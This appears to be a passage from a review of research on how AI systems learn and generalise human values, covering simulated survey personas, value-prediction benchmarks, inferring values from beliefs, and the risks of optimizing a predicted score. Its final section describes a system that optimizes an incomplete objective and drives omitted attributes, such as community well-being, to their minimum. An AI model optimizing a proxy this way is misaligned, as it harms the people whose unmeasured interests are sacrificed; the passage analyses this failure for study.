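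When a model answers each question separately, a persona's answers can be correlated only through its profile. The correlations are therefore very sensitive to how strongly the model's answers depend on party. Suppose a population is half Democrats and half Republicans, and 70% of Democrats but only 30% of Republicans support each of two policies. If party is the only link between the two opinions, their correlation is 0.16. A model that exaggerates the figures to 90% and 10% doubles the gap between the parties and quadruples the correlation to 0.64. Overall support for each policy is still 50%, so a check of the marginals would miss the error.

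Bang and colleagues confirmed that matching the simulated answers to the human totals for every question doesn't correct the links between answers. After this adjustment in the survey of 622 people, opinions on unrelated issues were still 1.5 times as correlated in Qwen's simulated answers as in people's answers, and 2.4 times as correlated in Gemma's. Matching the totals within each party necessarily removes the excess gap between parties, but the correlations were still less accurate than those from a second sample of real people, because the adjustment can't add links between opinions within a party that the personas lacked.

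### Why adding randomness is a false remedy

Researchers have tried to weaken the correlations between simulated opinions by raising a model's temperature (a setting that makes its choices more random), by instructing it that real people hold mixed views, or by writing a life story for each persona. These methods can lower the correlations just by making each persona's answers less predictable. Suppose two opinions would correlate at 0.5 among perfectly consistent personas but correlate at only 0.2 among real people. Adding noise until only 40% of the variation in each answer reflects lasting differences between personas would lower the correlation to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. This matches the correlation among real people, but the lasting part of the personas' opinions is still correlated at 0.5, and many personas would answer differently if asked again.

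Bang and colleagues could detect this because most of the 622 survey respondents had answered the same questions again ten days later. With Qwen, the standard methods and remedies reached only 33% to 59% of human test-retest reliability, which measures how well people's answers on one occasion match their answers on another. Real people switched sides of the scale in 8.1% of cases and these personas in 14.9% to 18.1%, so a simulated panel would have shown about twice as much change of opinion as really occurred. When the researchers forced the personas to answer consistently, opinions on unrelated issues were again 1.6 to 1.9 times too correlated. With Gemma, most of the remedies left the personas fairly consistent but the correlations too high.

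The researchers' own method, which gives the paper its title, makes personas differ in lasting ways. Besides the usual profile, each persona gets a level of interest in politics and an importance rating for each of six of Schwartz's values. It also gets statements about its views, for example that they are noticeably more conservative on taxes than those of most people who share its general politics. Personas with less interest in politics depart from their party more often. A program draws these traits at random, without using any respondent's answers. The researchers then sharpen each persona's probabilities so that it answers consistently, and adjust the totals to match published results for each party.

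With Qwen, this brought correlations between unrelated issues in the survey of 622 people down to 1.10 times the human level, compared with 1.06 for a second human sample. Reliability was 95% of the human level. Because noise alone can reduce the error in correlations, Bang and colleagues also compared all the methods at the same reliability, 90% of the human level. Their personas then had the smallest error in all six combinations of the two open models and three surveys. In the survey of 622 people, the error with Qwen was 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best rival and 1.10 for a second human sample. The closest result was for Gemma on federal spending, where their personas had an error of 0.54 and the best rival 0.60, and their personas beat every rival in only 76% of random half-samples.

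The links between the personas' opinions were still less accurate than those in a second human sample. The personas also overreacted to news stories. Reading a story that framed an issue a particular way moved real people's opinions on it by 0.10 standard deviations on average, ordinary Qwen personas' by 0.64, and the improved personas' by 0.39 to 0.48. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the method beat its rivals when the researchers matched only the overall totals, but it lost to the best rival when they matched the totals for each party.

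The method also teaches the model very little about how values are related. It draws a persona's six value ratings independently, so tradition and self-direction, which conflict in Schwartz's theory, are unrelated among the personas. Removing the ratings raised Qwen's error from 1.68 to 1.78 but lowered Gemma's from 1.84 to 1.74. Removing the issue-by-issue departures from the party line raised both errors, to 1.85 for Qwen and 2.36 for Gemma. The improvement seems to come mainly from stable individual differences that weaken the influence of the party line.

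### Lost or exaggerated?

Williams and colleagues found the links between answers almost entirely missing, while Bang and colleagues found them exaggerated. Both can be right, because correlations can be too large on average and still have the wrong pattern. Suppose three pairs of opinions correlate at 0.4, 0.2 and 0.0 among real people, and at 0.7, 0.9 and 0.7 among simulated ones. The simulated correlations are nearly four times too large on average. Yet they score zero on the measure Williams and colleagues used, which tests whether the pairs more strongly linked in people are also more strongly linked in the simulation.

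The prompts also differed. Bang and colleagues told the models each person's party, in a country where party divides opinion on many issues, so this one fact could shift all of a persona's answers in the same direction. Williams and colleagues gave a single characteristic, such as being German or being a woman, and asked about subjects as different as religion and corruption. For most of their groups, that characteristic was less informative about politics than a party label.

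Bang and colleagues cite two other studies that fit this reading. By their account, Ma and Powell (2025) found that models predict fairly well how pairs of attitudes go together in a population. Shi and Haupt (2026) found that simulated philosophers' answers to different questions were too correlated, and that further training on preferences only partly corrected this. A model may therefore predict roughly which attitudes go together and still overstate the links when it simulates a person.

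### A sounder pattern, but too coherent

*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), a psychometric audit, found the same combination in predictions of people's attitudes to work rather than their basic values. The researchers gave 37 language models profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees, each containing eleven facts such as age, role and type of employer. The models then answered 68 questions about organisational change, engagement with work and job performance. The employees had answered the same questions as part of a sample of 263.

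The pattern of correlations in the best model's answers matched the human pattern at 0.81. The real answers of the same 100 people, compared with the full sample in the same way, scored 0.92. The best model's score is far higher than Phi-3 Mini's 0.09 and 0.16, probably in part because the models here were larger and newer, had richer profiles, and answered the whole questionnaire at once. The questions also came in sets, each designed to measure one thing, so a model could get much of the pattern right by treating two questions about enthusiasm for work as related.

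Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė are less impressed, because a statistical method called a Gaussian copula did as well without any language model. A copula models the distribution of answers to each question and the correlation between each pair of questions, then generates random answers with the same properties. Fitted to the other 163 employees, it scored 0.82 on the audit's overall measure of similarity, and the best language model scored 0.81. This is a good reason not to use a language model if a researcher already has survey data. It is weaker as a criticism of the models themselves, since the copula was fitted to 163 people's answers and the models had none. The similar scores suggest that the best models learned a good deal from their training text about how work attitudes are related.

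The models still made people seem more coherent than they are. The audit checked whether answers distinguished between related attitudes, such as doing one's own tasks well and contributing beyond them. The employees' answers failed this check for 33% of pairs of attitudes, and the models' answers failed for 67% on average. Employees with a better attitude to change also tended to be more engaged, and more engaged employees rated their own performance higher. This indirect link from attitude to performance was 0.16 in the human data and between 0.69 and 1.19 in the answers of five models. A separate check of seven indirect paths found statistically significant links on four of them in models' answers but not in the human data.

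The researchers estimated this indirect link from correlations across people, so it does not establish instrumental dependence, in which people would welcome change because it made them more engaged and value engagement because it made them perform better. A cheerful temperament that raised all three scores could produce the same link without anyone holding such beliefs. A system that inferred values from simulated employees could therefore overestimate the correlation and wrongly treat it as evidence that people value one thing for the sake of another.

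### Predicting one person's answers from their others

If people's values are linked, knowing many of a person's answers should help predict the rest. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, tested this with the World Values Survey. They rewrote its questions as statements such as "I feel very secure these days" and gave language models up to 200 statements that a real person had endorsed. The models then predicted that person's answers to 39 other questions. The tests used 800 people held back from a pool of more than 93,000.

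The general-purpose models of the time were 55% to 65% accurate on a version of the task that grouped similar answers together.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o, told nothing about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, told only demographic facts | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, given 200 of the person's statements | 63.5% |
| The most common answer worldwide | 65.0% |
| Answers of the most similar respondents | 73.7% |
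| Small model trained on the survey | 74.7% |

Given 200 statements about a person, GPT-4o did slightly worse than always guessing the most common answer. It still made some use of the links between values. The statements raised its score by 8.7 points, and looking up the most similar respondents improved on the most common answer by almost the same amount, 8.8 points. GPT-4o's main handicap on this version was that it lacked information about what most people answer, which the other methods took from the survey. On a version with finer distinctions between answers, the 200 statements raised GPT-4o's score by only 2.5 points, while the lookup gained 10.8.

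The trained model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, is better evidence that a predictor can learn these links. It learned from the answers of 1,600 people per question and did slightly better than a lookup that could search the whole pool of about 92,000. The lookup scored only 70.4% when restricted to 1,600 people. The trained model's lead of nearly ten points over predicting the most common answer must come from information in the person's other statements. Some of those statements may mainly have indicated which country the person lived in, and the model's score doesn't show how much of the lead came from links between values within a country.

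GPT-4o is now several generations old, so its scores are out of date. Chiron has since outperformed leading general-purpose models in its developers' tests, but higher accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model has learned how one value relates to another or has become better at predicting the most common answer.

### Signs of Schwartz's circle

Schwartz's theory predicts more specifically which values go together. It arranges values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. Two studies from 2026 report that language models' outputs follow this circle. In one, a model inferred people's values, and in the other, researchers steered a model's own values.

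*Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) used a language model to infer values from people's private messages. Eighteen participants supplied 79 chat histories with friends, relatives, colleagues and others. The model, Gemma 3 27B, rated how strongly the participant expressed each of Schwartz's ten values in each conversation. The researchers then correlated the ratings across conversations, after adjusting for each participant's usual level. The average correlation between values fell steadily with their distance around Schwartz's circle of values, from 0.26 for neighbouring values to −0.17 for opposite ones. For example, in conversations where people expressed more stimulation (a liking for novelty and excitement), they also tended to express more hedonism and less conformity.

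These correlations compare conversations by the same person, which suits Schwartz's explanation of the circle better than comparing different people does. The main reason to doubt them is that the researchers prompted the model to act as a specialist in Schwartz's theory. Descriptions of the circle are common in the text language models learn from, so after rating a conversation high on stimulation, the model might have rated it low on conformity because the theory predicts that pattern.

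Koo and colleagues have independent evidence for the ratings. Before seeing any results, participants judged whether they showed more of a given value in one relationship than in another. They made up to ten of these comparisons, chosen where the system had found the largest differences. Excluding neutral answers, they agreed with the system about the direction 71.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each comparison concerned only one value, so this supports the ratings but doesn't test the links between them. Asking the model to rate one value at a time, without mentioning Schwartz, would be a fairer test of whether his circle of values is present in the conversations.

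Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, studied the values that models themselves express, not their predictions about people. They asked four models to judge actions in everyday scenes before and after steering them towards one value, such as security, or away from one, such as hedonism. They did most of the steering by adding two to eight examples to the prompt. For each scene, they recorded how far the model's judgements shifted on each of Schwartz's ten values. They then measured how strongly the shifts in each value correlated with the shifts in the other nine.

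The values most strongly linked to others tended to be next to each other on Schwartz's circle, and often included conformity, tradition and security. Chen and Shen conclude that the shifts recover the circle, although they did not build it into their measure. If they are right, changing one value in a model changes others in roughly the way the theory describes for people.

The evidence they give for this claim is thin, because they support it with a plot and report no statistical test. The theory predicts that neighbours move together and opposites move apart, but their measure shows only how strongly each value is linked to all the others together. Two neighbours can both score highly on it without being linked to each other. The links were also weak. Their index of overall coupling ran from 0.09 to 0.15 in the experiments with prompts. By their formula, leaving out each value's perfect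 correlation with itself, that means a typical correlation of only about 0.03 to 0.05 between the shifts in any two values.

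## Extending known values to new cases

Researchers can use a survey to check a prediction only if people have answered the relevant question, and people care about far more than anyone will ever ask them about. For example, de Font-Reaulx writes that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had to run away from one. A system that learned only from his behaviour would have no direct evidence of this value. He calls the task of working out such values the value generalization problem.

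He represents a value as an outcome paired with a number, which stands for how the person would judge that outcome if they came across it. People can therefore value things they have never thought about. Their choices and statements reveal the numbers for some outcomes, but a system could learn all of those perfectly without learning the rest. This gap matters more as systems become more capable. A program that picks the next song only needs a person's values about music, but a system that could introduce new technologies or cause disasters would need people's values about things that have never happened.

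Statistical prediction can extend known preferences to some new cases, as when a service recommends music, but de Font-Reaulx doubts that this works for everything people care about. Many values depend on personal circumstances. High earners may be more likely to prefer opera to country music, but no such pattern will settle whether a particular woman wants her brother to move in with her. When an outcome has no precedent, there is also no data to generalize from.

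### Inferring one value from another

People seem to make this kind of inference easily. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin would rather not have a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. He infers this by assuming that the cousin values his health and believes that scorpions threaten it.

His other example is Miriam, who doesn't want the flu and believes a vaccine would help. Anyone who knows this can infer that she values being vaccinated and will probably get the injection. Conversely, someone who sees her getting the injection can infer that she wants to be vaccinated, and from this that she wants to avoid the flu.

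Psychologists have developed Bayesian theory of mind models, which infer what people want and believe from what they do. The models weigh each explanation of an action by how likely it was beforehand and how well it accounts for the action. De Font-Reaulx proposes extending them to also infer values from other values. Such a model could predict that people would hate an unprecedented catastrophe because it would destroy things they are already known to care about.

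De Font-Reaulx concludes that human values are not irreducibly complex. This seems too strong. His own examples of what people value include burgers, freedom of speech, Liverpool scoring, the preservation of the tiger and a proof of Fermat's last theorem. A fan may want Liverpool to score for no further reason, in which case knowing her views on health won't help predict this. Instrumental links explain why people value the means to things they care about for their own sake, but a system must still learn what those things are. He cites many neuroscience studies that explain motivation by calculations of expected value. These support the claim that people value some things as means, but they don't show that people value only a few things for their own sake.

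### What a vaccination is worth

In an appendix, de Font-Reaulx proposes a formula for the total value V(*o*) that a person gives to an outcome *o*:

V(*o*) = r(*o*) + Impact(*o*, *x*₁) + … + Impact(*o*, *x*ₙ).

Here r(*o*) is the intrinsic value of *o*, and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the other outcomes that it affects. The impact on each is the difference that *o* makes to its expected value. Writing ¬*x* for "*x* does not happen",

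Impact(*o*, *x*) = [V(*x*)P(*x*|*o*) + V(¬*x*)P(¬*x*|*o*)] − [V(*x*)P(*x*|¬*o*) + V(¬*x*)P(¬*x*|¬*o*)].

The probabilities are the person's own beliefs, which may be wrong.

Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0. She thinks her risk is 10% without the vaccine and 4% with it, and she doesn't mind the injection. Being vaccinated is then worth (−100 × 0.04) − (−100 × 0.10) = 6 to her. If she knew she was already immune, both risks would be zero, so the vaccine would be worth 0 to her, which makes sense because it wouldn't change her risk.

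The formula has a problem with longer chains. Suppose that making an appointment raises Miriam's chance of getting vaccinated from 20% to 90%. The appointment should be worth 0.7 × 6 = 4.2. We can check this by calculating her risk of flu directly. Without the appointment, her risk is 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.8%, and with it, her risk is 4.6%. The appointment therefore lowers her risk of losing 100 by 4.2 percentage points, which is worth 4.2.

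But the formula appears to give 8.4. It requires a value for *not* being vaccinated, which it sets at −6 because going without the vaccine raises her risk by 6 points. The difference between being vaccinated and not is then 12, and 0.7 × 12 = 8.4. The formula counts the same benefit twice, once as a gain from having the vaccine and once as a loss from lacking it. Each further link doubles the value again, so a reminder that made the appointment more likely would get four times its proper value.

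De Font-Reaulx says he simplified the formula in two ways, but both concern whether the probabilities reflect causes or only correlations. The probabilities in this example are already causal, so correcting those simplifications would still give 8.4. A better fix is to add up only the changes in *intrinsic* value that an outcome causes, however many steps away they are. The appointment then affects one thing Miriam cares about for its own sake, the flu, and is worth 4.2. His main argument does not depend on the formula, only on the claim that Miriam wants the vaccine because of what she thinks it will do.

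Even the repaired formula leaves out interactions, because it adds up the effects on separate outcomes. For the old woman who thought that freedom would make her safer, it gives 4.6, but freedom was worth 6.4 to her. A system using the formula could therefore get the link between freedom and safety exactly right and still undervalue freedom. Adding "living as she likes without fear" to the list as a further outcome worth 3 supplies the missing 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.

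### How the "because" gets lost

De Font-Reaulx says researchers neglect these links because of how they represent values. A utility function can record how much Miriam values being vaccinated and being free of flu, but not that she values one because of the other.

Suppose her colleague Tom also gives 6 to being vaccinated and 100 to avoiding the flu. Unlike Miriam, he thinks the vaccine is useless, and he wants it for the small bonus their employer pays vaccinated staff. If they read that this year's vaccine doesn't work, Miriam's 6 will fall to 0, but Tom's won't change.

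This slightly understates what utility functions can represent. Decision theorists usually assign utilities to complete outcomes and represent a person's beliefs separately, as probabilities. Miriam would give the same utility to staying healthy with the vaccine and staying healthy without it, which shows that she doesn't care about the vaccine for its own sake. Her utilities and probabilities together imply the 6. De Font-Reaulx himself mentions this sort of decision theory as a way to represent her case. The reason she values the vaccine is lost when a system learns one number for each item and nothing about beliefs, as reward models usually do.

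He makes a related criticism of inverse reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the reward of a situation is what it is worth in itself, while its value includes everything it is likely to lead to. A program that watched Miriam get vaccinated might conclude that being vaccinated is rewarding. It would then have misunderstood her and have no way to infer that she wants to avoid the flu. However, inverse reinforcement learning generally assumes that people plan ahead. If the program's model of the world included the flu, it could explain her choice by a penalty for being ill. Her behaviour alone wouldn't require that explanation, since many reward functions would fit it.

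Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that learning from comparisons can lead to the confusion even with unlimited data. They begin with Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. In the first case a helpful assistant would cook more vegetables, and in the second it would look for healthier ice cream.

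The standard method assumes that people judge each clip of behaviour only by what happens in it. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also consider where each clip leads. In the simplest case, people compare two single steps from the same starting point. If these comparisons connect every situation to every other, the learned reward of each situation equals its full value plus a constant. Miriam's expected loss is 4 if she is vaccinated and 10 if she isn't, so the learned reward would put "vaccinated" 6 points above "unvaccinated", as though she enjoyed being vaccinated. This function predicts her choices between the two perfectly, but it would still score "vaccinated" higher if she became immune.

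With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value. How often this happens in practice depends on how much raters think about the future. Marklund and colleagues cite the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues as a case where learned rewards reflected what people expected to happen later.

### Objections to inferring values from values

To learn Miriam's reason, a model still has to infer her values and beliefs together. If she would give up 6 points for the vaccine, she might value the flu at −100 and think the vaccine cuts her risk by 6 percentage points. But she might also value the flu at −200 and expect a cut of 3 percentage points, or value it at −60 and expect a cut of 10. All three explanations fit her choice about the vaccine, but each implies a different amount she would give up to escape a case of flu that she was otherwise certain to catch. A model that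 represents her beliefs separately from her values could at least use anything she said about how well the vaccine works.

False beliefs create a further difficulty. De Font-Reaulx imagines someone who smokes only because they wrongly think it hardly affects their health, and he leaves open whether an AI system should help them do it. Suppose Miriam falsely believes, from something she read, that the vaccine raises her risk from 10% to 12%. Being vaccinated is then worth −2 to her, but a system using the true probabilities would get 6. The −2 predicts what she will do, while the 6 reflects what she would want if she knew the facts. A model of her reasons can produce both numbers, whereas a model trained only to predict her choices produces just the −2, without showing that it rests on a mistake. Neither model determines which number an assistant should act on.

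Mistakes about a person's beliefs can also spread. A system that saw Miriam refuse the vaccine and assumed she knew the true risks would have to conclude that she hated injections by more than 6 points or didn't much mind the flu. It might then apply this conclusion to every other medical decision it made for her.

De Font-Reaulx reports no experiment, and his examples don't clearly favour his method over statistical prediction. Almost nobody wants a scorpion in the bedroom, so a program that assumed each person wants what most people want would also correctly predict what Macron's cousin wants. Unprecedented catastrophes may also be less of a problem for statistical prediction than he suggests. Nobody has lived through an asteroid winter, but novelists and scientists have written a great deal about how bad one would be. Language models learn from this writing, and they may well have learned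 the kind of inference he describes from it too.

The blog post *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) gives a more radical reason to expect this. It claims that human values are mainly linguistic concepts that people hold in webs of association and learn largely through language. If so, text would be an unusually good source for learning them. The post describes itself as speculative and almost certainly wrong in many respects, so its claim is better treated as a hypothesis than as evidence.

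A fairer test would use invented cases in which the popular answer is wrong. Researchers could describe a made-up disease, a treatment for it, and a person who, unlike everyone else in the story, believes the treatment causes the disease. A system that inferred values through beliefs should predict that this person would refuse the treatment, while one that relied on what most people want would predict that the person would accept it.

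### Do values pass through a bottleneck?

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a different reason for optimism. It argues that evolution can adjust what people want only through a small number of channels in the brain, because a small genetic change must be able to produce a specific change in behaviour. If all motivation passes through these channels, describing what drives a person might take about ten numbers instead of a thousand. The post suggests this would also explain why people's values are inconsistent, since squeezing a lot of information into a few numbers loses some of it.

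To estimate how much this would help, the post uses a result by the computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng. They calculated how many demonstrations of a task are enough for a program to do it nearly as well as the demonstrator. It suffices to have

*m* ≥ 2*k* ln(2*k*/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)²).

Here *k* is the number of features the reward depends on, ε is the acceptable shortfall in performance, and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. The discount factor γ determines how far ahead the task requires planning. With the post's choices of ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives these numbers of demonstrations.

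| | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| **Planning about 10 steps ahead (γ = 0.9)** | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| **Planning about 100 steps ahead (γ = 0.99)** | 120 million | 21 billion |

The post concludes that we are doomed if learning complex values takes 20 billion samples, but that a bottleneck might make the problem solvable by cutting the number by a factor of about 200. (The formula gives 177.)

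The calculation can't support the first half of this conclusion. Abbeel and Ng's formula gives a number of demonstrations that is *enough* in the worst case, but the post treats it as the number a program *needs*, which could be far smaller. If the figures were real requirements, they would be discouraging even for simple values, because nobody will demonstrate anything 120 million times. The formula also guarantees only that the program performs as well as the demonstrator, which it can do without discovering the demonstrator's reward function.

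The post claims confidence only in the direction of the effect, not in the numbers. The direction is plausible, since a person with fewer separate values should take less data to learn. It is less clear that people do have few values. A commenter objected that the brain could learn complicated values from complicated experience even if its built-in rewards were simple. Another exchange was about evidence that a single direction in a language model's internal activity seems to track how good or bad something is. One commenter replied that a model probably has a single direction for elephants too, but you still couldn't explain elephants to an alien by sending it one number. The direction is useful only to a model that already knows a lot about elephants.

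The bottleneck argument and de Font-Reaulx's argument could both be right. People might have about ten intrinsic values and derive everything else from them through their beliefs. Their *preferences* would then vary in many more than ten ways. For example, Miriam and a woman who knows she is immune can both value the flu at −100, but the vaccine is worth 6 to Miriam and 0 to the immune woman.

This complicates the post's proposed test, in which researchers would ask people to make many comparisons and find the point at which further answers stop improving predictions much. According to the post, that point should come at around 150 comparisons if there are about ten dimensions. But if people have ten intrinsic values and thousands of different beliefs, it might come much later. If predictions stopped improving early, that could just mean the questions covered too few subjects.

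### Generalizing from similar cases

A simpler way to extend a value is to assume that people will judge similar things similarly. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) studied whether this works better when a system's similarity judgements match people's. They wrote short descriptions of 50 actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated how moral each action was from 0 to 100 and judged how similar the actions were to one another. The researchers also obtained similarity judgements from 16 models that turn text into lists of numbers and from several GPT models.

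A simple learning program then used one model's similarity judgements at a time. It made up to 1,000 choices among 25 of the actions, and after each choice it received roughly the human rating of that action. After that, it had to choose among the other 25 without feedback. It estimated the rating of each unfamiliar action from the ratings of the familiar ones, giving more weight to those the model judged more similar.

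The closer a model's similarity judgements were to people's, the better the actions the program chose, both while it was learning and on the unfamiliar actions. It also chose fewer actions that people rated below 50. Wynn and colleagues repeated the experiment with ratings of ten different qualities, including honesty and fairness, and got similar results for all of them except difficulty. For difficulty, human-like similarity judgements made no significant difference on unfamiliar actions. They suspect that how difficult an action is varies too much from one person to another. When they replaced the human ratings with the number of characters in each description, human-like similarity judgements no longer worked best, so they aren't better for learning everything.

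These results come from obsolete models and a small set of actions rated by English speakers in the United States, but they are reasonable evidence that a shared sense of similarity helps with generalization. The program learned each of the ten qualities separately, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could have used one quality to predict another.

Similarity can also mislead when one thing is a means to another. Wynn and colleagues measured similarity for the GPT models by asking how *related* two descriptions were. Catching the flu and getting a flu vaccine are closely related, so a model might rate them 0.8. If a program of this type had learned only that catching the flu was worth −100, it would then predict that getting the vaccine was worth −80. To get the sign right, the program would need to know *how* the two were related.

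### The Deep Value Benchmark

When two cases are similar in one respect and different in another, a predictor has to determine which respect matters. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, all of whom happen to work in family medicine. An assistant that correctly inferred the patient's preference would recommend any doctor who explains the options well, but one that relied on specialty might recommend only family doctors, including some who explain nothing.

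The benchmark creates such coincidences on purpose. In each set of examples, a user chooses between AI assistants and always picks the one that combines a certain value with a certain superficial feature. The test question then separates the value from the feature. In one set, the user is choosing an assistant for legal work.

| | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| **Examples** | Avoids harm, gives frequent updates (always chosen) | Corrects past errors, gives few updates |
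| **Test** | Avoids harm, gives few updates | Corrects past errors, gives frequent updates |

A model should predict the first option in the test if it infers that the user cares about avoiding harm, and the second if it infers that the user cares about frequent updates.

Ashkinaze and colleagues took six of their values from the moral duties listed by the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as keeping faith and not injuring others, and five from Schwartz's theory. GPT-4o suggested the superficial features, and crowdworkers helped select 20 pairs that seemed shallow, widely applicable and neutral, meaning most people wouldn't think one side better. The researchers combined values, features and eight settings, including health care and finance, into 400 sets. They gave each model 5, 20 or 40 examples from a set and then one test question. There were ten questions for each set and number of examples,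 or 12,000 in total.

The nine models followed the value 30% of the time on average, below the 50% expected by chance. The lowest rate was 23%, for GPT-4.1 mini, and the highest was 40%, for Gemini 2.0 Flash. More examples made almost no difference, with rates of 31%, 30% and 30%. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones from the same family, though they did better in two of the five comparisons.

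### Is following the feature a mistake?

The examples can't show that the models were wrong, because they support both readings equally well. The user always got the preferred value and the preferred feature together, so the examples don't indicate which mattered more. More examples of the same kind don't settle this, which may be why they made no difference. There is also no right answer to compare with, because the users are imaginary. A real client choosing legal software might easily care more about how often it interrupts her than about whether it focuses on preventing errors or correcting them.

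In that set, the value and the feature aren't clearly separate. Two of the four chosen options describe frequent updates as a way to prevent problems, so the user may want updates *in order to* avoid harm. That would be an instrumental dependence of the kind de Font-Reaulx describes. The benchmark instead treats the value and the feature as unrelated and competing. We can't tell from one sample how common this problem is, but it would make some of the "shallow" answers reasonable.

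Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the value isn't always reasonable. They suggest that differences between models or changes over time may be more informative than the raw rates. They also call the perfect coincidence between value and feature a worst case.

In a follow-up experiment on a sample of 1,302 questions, the models were told to go by the user's underlying values and to ignore shallow preferences if the two conflicted. This instruction largely removes the ambiguity, but the models still followed the value only 33% of the time. If they had ignored the superficial feature and failed to identify the value, they would have scored about 50%, so the feature was apparently still influencing them. Asking the models to reason step by step without this instruction lowered the rate to 25%, and their explanations often mentioned the superficial features.

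When told that a user preferred one value to another, the models picked the matching option 95% of the time, so their difficulty seems to lie in working out from examples which value is at stake. The results for individual values fit this explanation. The rate reached 51% when the preferred value was tradition and 42% when it was universalism (concern for everyone's welfare). Respect for traditional culture and religion is unusual in a description of office software, so it may have been easier to notice. In an exploratory analysis, models were more likely to follow values that they themselves rated as conceptually distinctive.

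It isn't known whether people would do better, because the benchmark has no human baseline on the main task. In one check on the materials, crowdworkers were told which value a user preferred and correctly predicted the user's choice in 91% of 200 trials. In another, they were told which value and feature each option was supposed to express and matched the descriptions correctly 98% of the time, though they could have done so by looking at the features alone. Neither check required anyone to infer a value from a series of choices.

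Real users would provide a better baseline. Researchers could find people whose past choices combined a value with a feature, offer them options that separate the two, and record what they pick. Each pick would be the right answer for that case, and both models and other people could try to predict it.

It would also help to include one or two examples that break the tie. Suppose a model initially assigns a 70% probability to the user following the feature and 30% to the user following the value, on the assumption that users choose what they care about 95% of the time. If the user then gives up the feature to keep the value, the probability that they follow the value should rise from 30% to 89%. An initial bias towards features would do little harm if the model updated this quickly, but would be much more worrying if the new example had no effect. We can't tell from the published results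 which of these is the case.

The researchers tested models released in 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, and there don't appear to be published results for newer ones. The 30% figure is therefore weak evidence about current systems. Larger models did no better, which is a reason not to assume the problem has gone away, but that finding rests on five pairs of models from a single period.

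### Supplying the reason

When examples of preferences fit more than one value, an explanation of those preferences can determine which value a model learns. Anthropic describes an experiment in which researchers first trained two models on synthetic documents that explained a set of preferences about cheese. One model's documents attributed the preferences to valuing affordability, and the other's to supporting America. The researchers then trained both models on the same cheese preferences, and each model generalized towards the value its documents had described.

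According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program found that models followed their intended values better in situations the training hadn't covered if they were first taught the reasons for those values. In related work on its Claude models, Anthropic found that demonstrations of good behaviour often weren't enough, and that its best methods included teaching Claude to explain why some actions were better than others.

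These experiments concern the values that developers want a model to act on, so they don't show that a model can discover a person's reasons from their choices. They do suggest that asking for reasons is worthwhile. If the legal client had said once that she wanted frequent updates to catch harmful mistakes early, a system would have had the information it needed to decide what to do when another assistant offered to prevent those mistakes without the updates.

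## What happens when a system optimizes the predicted score

A system that searches for the option with the highest predicted score may choose one very different from the options people have judged. Prediction errors that were tiny on familiar options can be very large on that one.

Suppose a care home has 10 units of money to divide between its residents' safety and their freedom, and the true worth of a division is safety multiplied by freedom. The home currently spends 4 units on safety and 6 on freedom, a division worth 24. A developer asks the residents about small changes to this division and fits a linear predictor to their answers. An extra unit of safety would add 6, because it is multiplied by the 6 units of freedom, and an extra unit of freedom would add 4. The predictor therefore scores a division as 6 × safety + 4 × freedom.

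This predictor correctly favours moving a little money from freedom to safety. But it counts a unit of safety as worth 2 more than a unit of freedom no matter how little freedom is left, so it scores (10, 0) highest.

| Division (safety, freedom) | Predicted change from (4, 6) | True change |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | +2 | +1 |
| (6, 4) | +4 | 0 |
| (8, 2) | +8 | −8 |
| (10, 0) | +12 | −24 |

The best division is (5, 5), worth 25, and the one with the highest predicted score is worth nothing. An accuracy test might not reveal this. Up to 5 units of safety, more safety is better, so the predictor orders every pair of divisions in that range correctly.

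An additive predictor could also find the best division if it allowed for diminishing returns. The score log(safety) + log(freedom) ranks all divisions with some of each in the same order as multiplication does, and it peaks at (5, 5). It would still get some gambles wrong, like the additive scores for the old woman choosing between care arrangements, but it wouldn't send all the money to safety. So a system that optimizes its way to an extreme doesn't necessarily have a score that lacks an interaction.

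### When the score leaves something out

The best-known theory of such failures concerns attributes missing from the objective. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, resources are limited, and each attribute has a lowest possible level. If the robot's optimization converges to a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest level in that state. Otherwise the robot could score higher by slightly lowering an omitted attribute and using the freed resources to raise one in its objective.

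That is not always bad overall, so a second theorem gives conditions under which the person's utility eventually falls below any given level. Roughly, a large enough change to the world in any direction must make the resulting state infeasible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers value the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of these four quantities can't add up to more than 100, so the best possible state has 5 of each and is worth 20. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.1 of each, and if the other two fall to zero, the total is 14.1. In the simulation, true utility rose at first, then levelled off and fell. Because the values here are additive, interaction between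 them did not cause the harm.

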